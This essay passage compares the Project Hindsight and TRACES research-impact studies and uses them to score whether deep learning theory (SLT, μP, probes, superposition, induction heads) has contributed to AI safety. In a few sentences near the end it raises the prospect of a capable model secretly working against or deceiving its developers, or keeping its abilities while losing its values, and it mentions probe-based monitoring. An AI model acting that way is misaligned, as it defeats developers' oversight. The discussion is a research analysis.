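Critics quickly objected that Hindsight did not look back far enough, since basic research takes a long time to reach applications. Its data gave this objection some support. Basic research on an assigned problem typically took about nine years from conception to use in a weapons system, but some undirected research took 20 years or more.

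We can use the timing of the events in TRACES to estimate what a shorter window would have done. Thirty years before the innovation, 30 percent of the non-mission events had already happened, along with 22 percent of the mission-oriented ones. At 20 years the figures were 70 and 38 percent, and at 10 years they were 85 and 62 percent. A study that ignored everything earlier than a given date would have lost those events:

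| Events counted | Non-mission events left | Mission-oriented events left | Non-mission share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | about 70% |
| Last 30 years | 70% | 78% | 62–68% |
| Last 20 years | 30% | 62% | 41–53% |
| Last 10 years | 15% | 38% | 26–48% |

The last column gives a range because the result depends on when the development events happened. The lower figure applies if all of them fell inside the window, and the higher figure applies if they were spread over time like the mission-oriented research.

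With a 20-year window, the share of non-mission research falls from 70 percent to about half. This effect is large but leaves most of the gap unexplained. The table may exaggerate the effect, because Hindsight's window was longer for science than for technology. For a weapon whose development began in 1958, the teams could go back 13 years for technology and 23 for science.

The people who ran Hindsight thought others could extend their method further into the past, for example by comparing a military radio of 1966 with one of 1916. They expected this to be much harder, because almost every component had changed and the older history would be difficult to reconstruct.

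### What counts as an outcome and an event

Hindsight measured improvements, while TRACES covered whole inventions. If a weapon's predecessor had used a cruder form of some technology, the Hindsight teams traced that technology back only to the predecessor's development. A team studying a new radar therefore had no reason to credit the discovery of radio waves. A similar study of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ would compare it with the earlier classifiers, counting the use of probes as an advance but leaving out the invention of the neural network. Both approaches are reasonable, but an improvement to an existing product will nearly always seem to owe less to basic research than the original invention does.

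The two studies also defined basic research differently. TRACES's three classes seem to correspond roughly to Hindsight's science, technology and engineering. If they do, TRACES's 70 percent should be compared with Hindsight's 9 percent for science, which lowers the ratio between the studies from more than 200 to about 8. Hindsight reached 0.3 percent only by also asking what had motivated the research, often many years after it was done. The events it classed as science included work that led to information theory and the transistor. Most of that work was independent of any particular weapon, but Hindsight noted that the people guiding it knew what problems engineers faced. Hindsight found at most two undirected events, so it must have counted nearly all of this work as directed research. Another investigator might have classed some of it as research without a mission.

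Hindsight's 9 percent is 32 to 44 percentage points below the 41 to 53 percent that TRACES would have found in a 20-year window. The remaining causes of this gap are the choice of innovations, the rule about predecessors and the definition of an event. Nobody can separate their effects using the published figures, because the two studies have no case in common.

Counting events is also unreliable because the result depends on how the work is divided. If an invention depended on one long mathematical study and nine engineering tests, research in mathematics would supply 10 percent of the events. If the same study had been published as three papers, and each counted as an event, the share would be 25 percent. A Hindsight event was supposed to be short enough to have a single manager and to end with a demonstration that the idea was feasible. This definition fits the development of a new steel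 better than a theory that takes shape over decades. Anyone counting cases in deep learning has to decide, for instance, whether μP is one contribution or the last of several.

Both percentages also give every event the same weight. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering defended this by arguing that every advance in a system was needed. The transistor, for example, would have been of little use in a missile's guidance computer if the other parts had stayed large and unreliable. This argument is the necessity test again, and it doesn't justify giving events from different systems equal weight. Five to seven events produced the new howitzer, while a roughly comparable improvement from one Minuteman missile to the next took about 50. Each howitzer event thus achieved seven to ten times as much, but still counted as one of the 710.

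### Shares and productivity

A count of contributions, even a perfect one, has to be compared with how much of each kind of research people did before it can show which kind is most productive. Hindsight compared organizations this way and found that universities, industry and the military's own laboratories had each produced a share of the events within a few percentage points of their share of the funding for applied research. None stood out as more efficient, although a raw count would have made the organizations with the most funding look best.

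Both studies started from successful technologies and worked backward, so they could show what successful projects had drawn on, but not how many similar projects had produced nothing useful. Neither could therefore settle how productive basic research is. The same reasoning applies to research on neural networks. If ten times as many people run experiments as prove theorems, and experiments produce ten times as many useful results, the two are equally productive per person.

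The Defense Department's analysts nevertheless used their findings to suggest how to divide a budget. The median science event had cost about $60,000 and the median technology event about $45,000. From these costs and the share of events of each kind, they suggested that a sponsor interested only in weapons might spend about a tenth as much on mathematics and physical science as on weapons technology. They cautioned against applying this ratio directly to the department's budget, partly because its categories did not match theirs. The suggestion also assumes that future weapons will draw on science in the same proportion as past ones, and that the older science they depend on will remain available without further support.

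## How the choice of definitions changes the count

Project Hindsight and TRACES reached opposite conclusions partly because they counted by different rules. To see how much the rules matter for deep learning, we can score the same ten cases under several sets of rules. Eight of the cases have already come up, and the other two are induction heads and the tools of singular learning theory.

### Induction heads and singular learning theory

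An induction head is a part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that came after it. If a story has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again, the head makes "Lovelace" more likely. Interpretability researchers discovered these heads, and Simon and colleagues list them among the findings that gave theorists something to explain.

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning, in which a learner assigns probabilities to different settings of the weights and revises them as data come in. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators developed it to cover models, such as neural networks, whose parameters can sometimes change without changing what the model does. If a neuron never becomes active, for example, its outgoing weights can take any value without affecting the output. Classical statistics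 usually assumes that any change in a model's parameters changes its behavior.

Its central quantity is the learning coefficient $\lambda$. Near a good solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^\lambda$, so a low $\lambda$ means that many nearby settings do almost as well. With $n$ training examples, Bayesian learning favors regions where

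$$nL+\lambda\ln n$$

is low, $L$ being the loss. Daniel Murfet, who studies SLT at the University of Melbourne, gave a simple illustration to Filan, in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. If the loss near a solution is a sum of ten squares, $\lambda$ is 5. If it is a sum of eight, with two directions left free, $\lambda$ is 4. Suppose that the ten-square solution has a loss lower by 0.01. It becomes the favorite only when $0.01n$ exceeds $\ln n$, at about 650 examples, and learning then jumps from the simpler solution to the more accurate one.

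Researchers have turned this theory into measuring tools. Murfet's group estimated $\lambda$ during training and found that a transformer with about three million weights developed in four or five stages, most of which are hard to see in the loss curve. Hoogland describes another tool, susceptibilities, which measure how a network's components respond when some of the data get more weight. A standard decomposition of these measurements separated the heads of the induction circuit from the other heads. But the theorems concern Bayesian learning, and developers train networks with gradient descent. Murfet told Filan that nobody has rigorously justified the step from one to the other.

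### Ten cases scored

The scores below are this reference's own judgments. A question mark means that a score could easily go the other way. "Deployed safety practice" includes the assessments that companies make before they release a model. A contribution is necessary if, without it, nobody would have had an equivalent practice or finding by October 2026. "Equivalent" means serving the same purpose by any method, because otherwise probes would be trivially necessary for monitoring by probes.

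| Case | Theorems | Learning mechanics | Science of deep learning | Deployed safety practice | Safety research | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization bounds | Yes | No | Yes | No | Contributed? | They do not predict training, but SLT researchers took up the puzzle they left |
| Random-label experiments | No | No | Yes | No | Contributed? | An experiment that gave people grounds to drop the old bounds |
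| μP | Yes? | Yes | Yes | No | Contributed? | Rests on proofs about wide networks; has changed reading advice more than safety work |
| Scaling laws | No | Yes? | Yes | Contributed? | Contributed | Fitted, not derived; belief in them helped move Murfet toward alignment |
| Reward-model overoptimization | No | Yes? | Yes | Contributed? | Contributed | Later research builds on the curve, but developers already used KL penalties |
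| Superposition model | No | Yes? | Yes | Contributed | Contributed | Prompted the SAE work behind a tool that Anthropic uses to assess models |
| Modular addition | No | No | Yes | No | Contributed | A proof of concept, found by taking one network apart |
| Probes | No | No | Yes? | Contributed; necessary? | Contributed | Google monitors Gemini with them, but they are ordinary logistic regression |
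| Induction heads | No | No | Yes | No | Contributed | Now a test case for methods that search for circuits |
| SLT tools | Yes? | Yes | Yes | No | Contributed; necessary? | Proofs cover only Bayesian learners; few others studied the mathematics |

Probes and SLT are both marked as possibly necessary, but for different reasons. Other monitors can do what probes do, but at far greater cost. Murfet said that as far as he knew, only Watanabe's circle had really studied how Bayesian learning proceeds in the models SLT covers. If so, hardly anyone could have replaced them.

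The next table shows how many cases pass each combination of tests. The lower figure excludes cases that depend on a doubtful score, and the higher figure includes them.

| Outcome and link | Theorems | Learning mechanics | Science of deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary for deployed safety practice | 0 | 0 | 0–1 |
| Contributed to deployed safety practice | 0 | 0–3 | 1–4 |
| Necessary for safety research | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
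| Contributed to safety research | 0–3 | 1–5 | 6–10 |

Theory has no successes under the strictest definitions and succeeds in all ten cases under the loosest. Someone who agrees with every score in the table could therefore report either that deep learning theory has done nothing for safety or that it has never failed.

The choice of link changes the count most. The loosest definitions count all ten cases. If we tighten only one choice, the count falls to one when we require necessity, three when we require theorems, four when we require deployed use, and six when we exclude doubtful scores. The ranking is the same if we loosen the four choices in every possible order and average each one's effect, as in a Shapley value. By that measure, the link accounts for 3.25 of the ten cases, the definition of theory for 2.75, the outcome for 2.25 and the treatment of doubt for 1.75.

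If we ask only whether a case contributed, the definition of theory affects the count most. For deployed practice, much of the count then depends on how we classify the superposition model, because it is the only firm contribution among the cases that might belong to learning mechanics.

### A practical success that is not a safety success

μP gets no credit in the table for deployed safety practice. If any use by AI developers counted, μP would be theory's best case. Chan calls it the main application of deep learning theory, but probably not the main application to safety. He cited it as evidence against people who dismiss theory for having no successes, but he also wrote that the lack of other successes is evidence for their view.

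μP can therefore be irrelevant to a count of past safety progress and still be relevant to a forecast. It shows that theorists can calculate something about large networks that turns out to be right. It also shows why "practical use" is a poor substitute for safety. Cheaper tuning helps anyone who trains a large model, and a person who thinks that AI is advancing too fast might give μP a negative score, as some safety researchers do with RLHF. The table allows no negative scores, which flatters every case that also made AI more capable.

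### What the list leaves out

All ten cases are on the list because people already argue about them. An investigator who started from safety practice would get a different list. Of the six groups of activities in the system card for Claude Opus 5, only the white-box analyses and perhaps the misuse classifiers are obviously connected to any of the ten cases. Post-training, capability tests and outside testing come mostly from experiment and engineering. A count of ten out of ten at the loosest setting is therefore weak evidence of how much safety practice depends on this research.

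The list also counts very different amounts of work as single cases. Generalization bounds took many people decades, while induction heads are one finding. Splitting the bounds into four cases (VC dimension, Rademacher complexity, weight size and stability) would raise the highest count for theorems from three to six.

Failed projects are missing here too, apart from a few famous disappointments, and the gaps probably affect some kinds of research more than others. A theorem that leads nowhere can still be true and publishable, so theory's failures are easier to see than failed experiments, which researchers often leave unpublished. Companies describe interpretability work in their system cards but seldom reveal which theoretical results they used in training. Both practices make theory look worse than it is. But some of the cases come from Simon and colleagues, who wrote to recruit people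 to theory and so had good reason to pick its best results.

The time window matters at least as much. The firm contributions to deployed practice in the table are SAE features and probes, and those scores rest on company reports from 2026. At the end of 2022 that column would probably have been empty, and interpretability would have looked as unproductive as theory does now. SLT has had an even longer delay. In 2024 Murfet told Filan that Watanabe's group had been developing the theory for 20 years, while his own had been applying it to deep learning for three or four. A window starting in 2020 would include the safety research but miss most of the mathematics behind it.

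### From past record to future effort

People usually want such a count for an argument about priorities. The argument is that theory should get less effort because it has contributed little to AI safety and past contributions predict future value.

Whether the opening premise is true depends on the definitions. It is true for theorems and deployed practice, where the count is zero even when the doubtful scores are included, but much weaker for learning mechanics and safety research. If an argument bases the premise on the failure of the old generalization bounds, it can justify reducing work only on bounds of that type. SLT makes different assumptions, so the argument doesn't extend to it, and it applies even less to interpretability, which counts as theory only under the broadest definition.

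An influential argument on AI safety forums uses the history of capabilities research to predict what will work for safety. Far more people have tried to make AI systems capable than to make them safe, and proofs have contributed little to capabilities. The argument concludes that deep learning seems not to yield to proofs and that safety researchers should expect no better. Morgan Rogers replied to an argument of this kind that theory drives architecture choices and improvements in training efficiency. This overstates theory's influence, since even Simon and colleagues say that developers found today's training methods largely by trial and error and that theory plays little role in everyday practice.

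Capabilities research is unusually well suited to trial and error. A developer who changes a model's architecture can measure the loss the same day, but researchers cannot safely test whether a model would deceive its developers once it had real power. The record of theory in capabilities is therefore a good guide only to safety problems that researchers can also test quickly, such as getting models to refuse harmful requests.

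### The average and the next researcher

Even a reliable record measures what a field has produced so far, but someone deciding where to work needs to know what one more person would add. The two can point in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $n$ researchers produce a total value of

$$V(n)=c\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{n}{10}\right)$$

so that each new person adds less than the one before. Let experiments have $c=100$ and 1,000 researchers, and theory $c=10$ and 50 researchers. The experimenters have produced 462 units and the theorists 18. The experimenters are also ahead per person, at 0.46 to 0.36. But the next experimenter would add only about 0.10 and the next theorist about 0.17, because the easy experiments are already done.

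Whether real research on AI safety resembles this example depends partly on how many people work on theory. According to *Quick paper review*, all but three or four independent AI safety groups gave up hope of a theory of deep learning long ago. Rogers argues that plenty of people already do iterative engineering, so safety might benefit if some of them applied their experience to theory.

Skeptics answer that safety researchers are the wrong group to count. They say the problem is not neglected, because academics in several fields want to know why deep learning works, and that the many unresolved research programs in those fields suggest it is not tractable either. One forum critic added that any insight into why gradient descent works would probably make AI more capable, and that a safety researcher would have to show that the benefit outweighs this. I find the capabilities objection stronger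 than the neglect objection, because academic theorists mostly study performance, and few ask what a network will do when its developers cannot check its behavior.

Theory may also have increasing returns. In Vaintrob's view, partial theories explain little until enough of them fit together. If so, the average value of past contributions is a poor guide to the value of the next one. This is only mildly encouraging, because nobody knows how many more partial theories are needed.

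### Delay, and the steam engine

To the objection that competent people have searched for a theory for decades without finding one, Simon and colleagues reply that large networks worth studying are recent, that the field has grown, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. The recency of large networks is the best of these reasons, because most of the past effort was made without the measurements that theorists now have. The comparison with slow sciences weakens their case if dangerous systems arrive within a few years. Murfet told Filan that this worry was personal for him. He had thought of his mathematics as bringing certain results forward by decades, and found it hard to continue once he believed that machines might soon produce them for a few cents, so he moved to alignment. AI systems might also shorten the delay by doing much of the theoretical work, although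 people would still have to understand the results well enough to rely on them.

Hoogland makes the most detailed argument that theory is worth waiting for, using the history of steam engines. In 1817 the boiler of a steam packet exploded at Norwich, killing ten people, and the House of Commons set up a select committee on steam engine safety. The committee recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves and pressure tests. It also foresaw that engines would run at higher temperatures and pressures, and asked for research into the laws involved. Thermodynamics followed over the next decades, and the kinetic theory of gases later explained its laws by the motion of molecules.

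Hoogland matches each part of this story to the present. More interpretable designs correspond to better iron, guardrails to safety valves, and tests for dangerous capabilities to pressure tests. Scaling laws correspond to the early gas laws, which described a trend without explaining it. The UK AI Security Institute corresponds to the select committee, and both have asked for deeper theory.

The story fits LeCun's observation that theory tends to follow invention, but it gives less support to the claim that theory made the machines safe. Recommending a safety valve didn't require thermodynamics. Sadi Carnot's founding study of 1824 was about how much work an engine can get from heat, while a boiler bursts because its plates are too weak for the pressure inside. By the table's standards, thermodynamics clearly contributed to better engines, but its contribution to fewer explosions would get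 a question mark. Hoogland also credits later work on phase transitions with showing when mechanical systems suddenly fail. That work is more relevant to safety, but it came long after the committee's practical advice.

Another difference is that boilers exploded one at a time, so engineers could learn from each accident. If the first serious failure of an AI system could be too large to recover from, nobody could rely on learning from accidents, and theory would be more valuable than it was for steam. The case for theory would then rest mostly on the nature of the risk rather than on the historical comparison.

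### Whether more capable systems will need theory more

Murfet expects this because of how developers align models, which is mostly by choosing training data. Some patterns in data, such as arithmetic, explain a great many examples. Reasoning and planning may be patterns of this kind, while the good behavior that developers add in fine-tuning may be shallower. A model might then keep its abilities but lose its values if circumstances change. Tests under familiar circumstances would not reveal the difference, so researchers would need a way to measure which structures are robust. Murfet told Filan that SLT might eventually supply such measurements, but that it was hard to say exactly how they would help with alignment.

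The underlying problem, as Hoogland states it more simply, is that two models can behave identically in training and differently once deployed. An advocate of experiment can answer that interpretability researchers might find the difference by looking inside the models. But those researchers need examples to check their methods on, and nobody has a confirmed example of a highly capable model secretly working against its developers. One forum participant who is generally skeptical of fundamental science accepted that, for such models, simple methods may already be close to the best that ordinary experiments can produce, and that doing much better would probably take a real scientific advance. Another reason for theory is that it might let researchers learn something about a model before training is complete, which matters if the model could be dangerous during testing.

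Needing a theory makes finding one more valuable but no more likely, and the poor record of theorists is evidence that the chance is low. The disagreement is therefore about whether iterative engineering can be enough. One defender of engineering conceded that if it never could, its good record in capabilities would be irrelevant and people should work on theory despite the odds, but he did not think engineering was bound to fail.

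Chan criticizes the classical program and learning mechanics, but he wants much more investment in theory and uses the record to choose among theories. He credits SLT with the distinct insight that the old theory used the wrong idea of generalization and ignored the many directions in which weights can change without affecting the loss. He also credits the Alignment Research Center's theory team and researchers in computational mechanics with distinct insights, though he doesn't claim that any of these approaches has succeeded yet. His position is more consistent than cutting investment in all theory, because the evidence against theory comes mostly from one kind.

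It also needs a stopping point, and the forum debates contain a reasonable candidate. A mathematician who works on SLT asked a skeptic whether he would change his mind if the theory yielded a nontrivial claim about what fine-tuning and RLHF do to a model, and experiments confirmed it. The skeptic replied that interesting predictions, or a notable improvement in forecasting a model's behavior, would change his view a great deal. The mathematician admitted that there were no such results yet.
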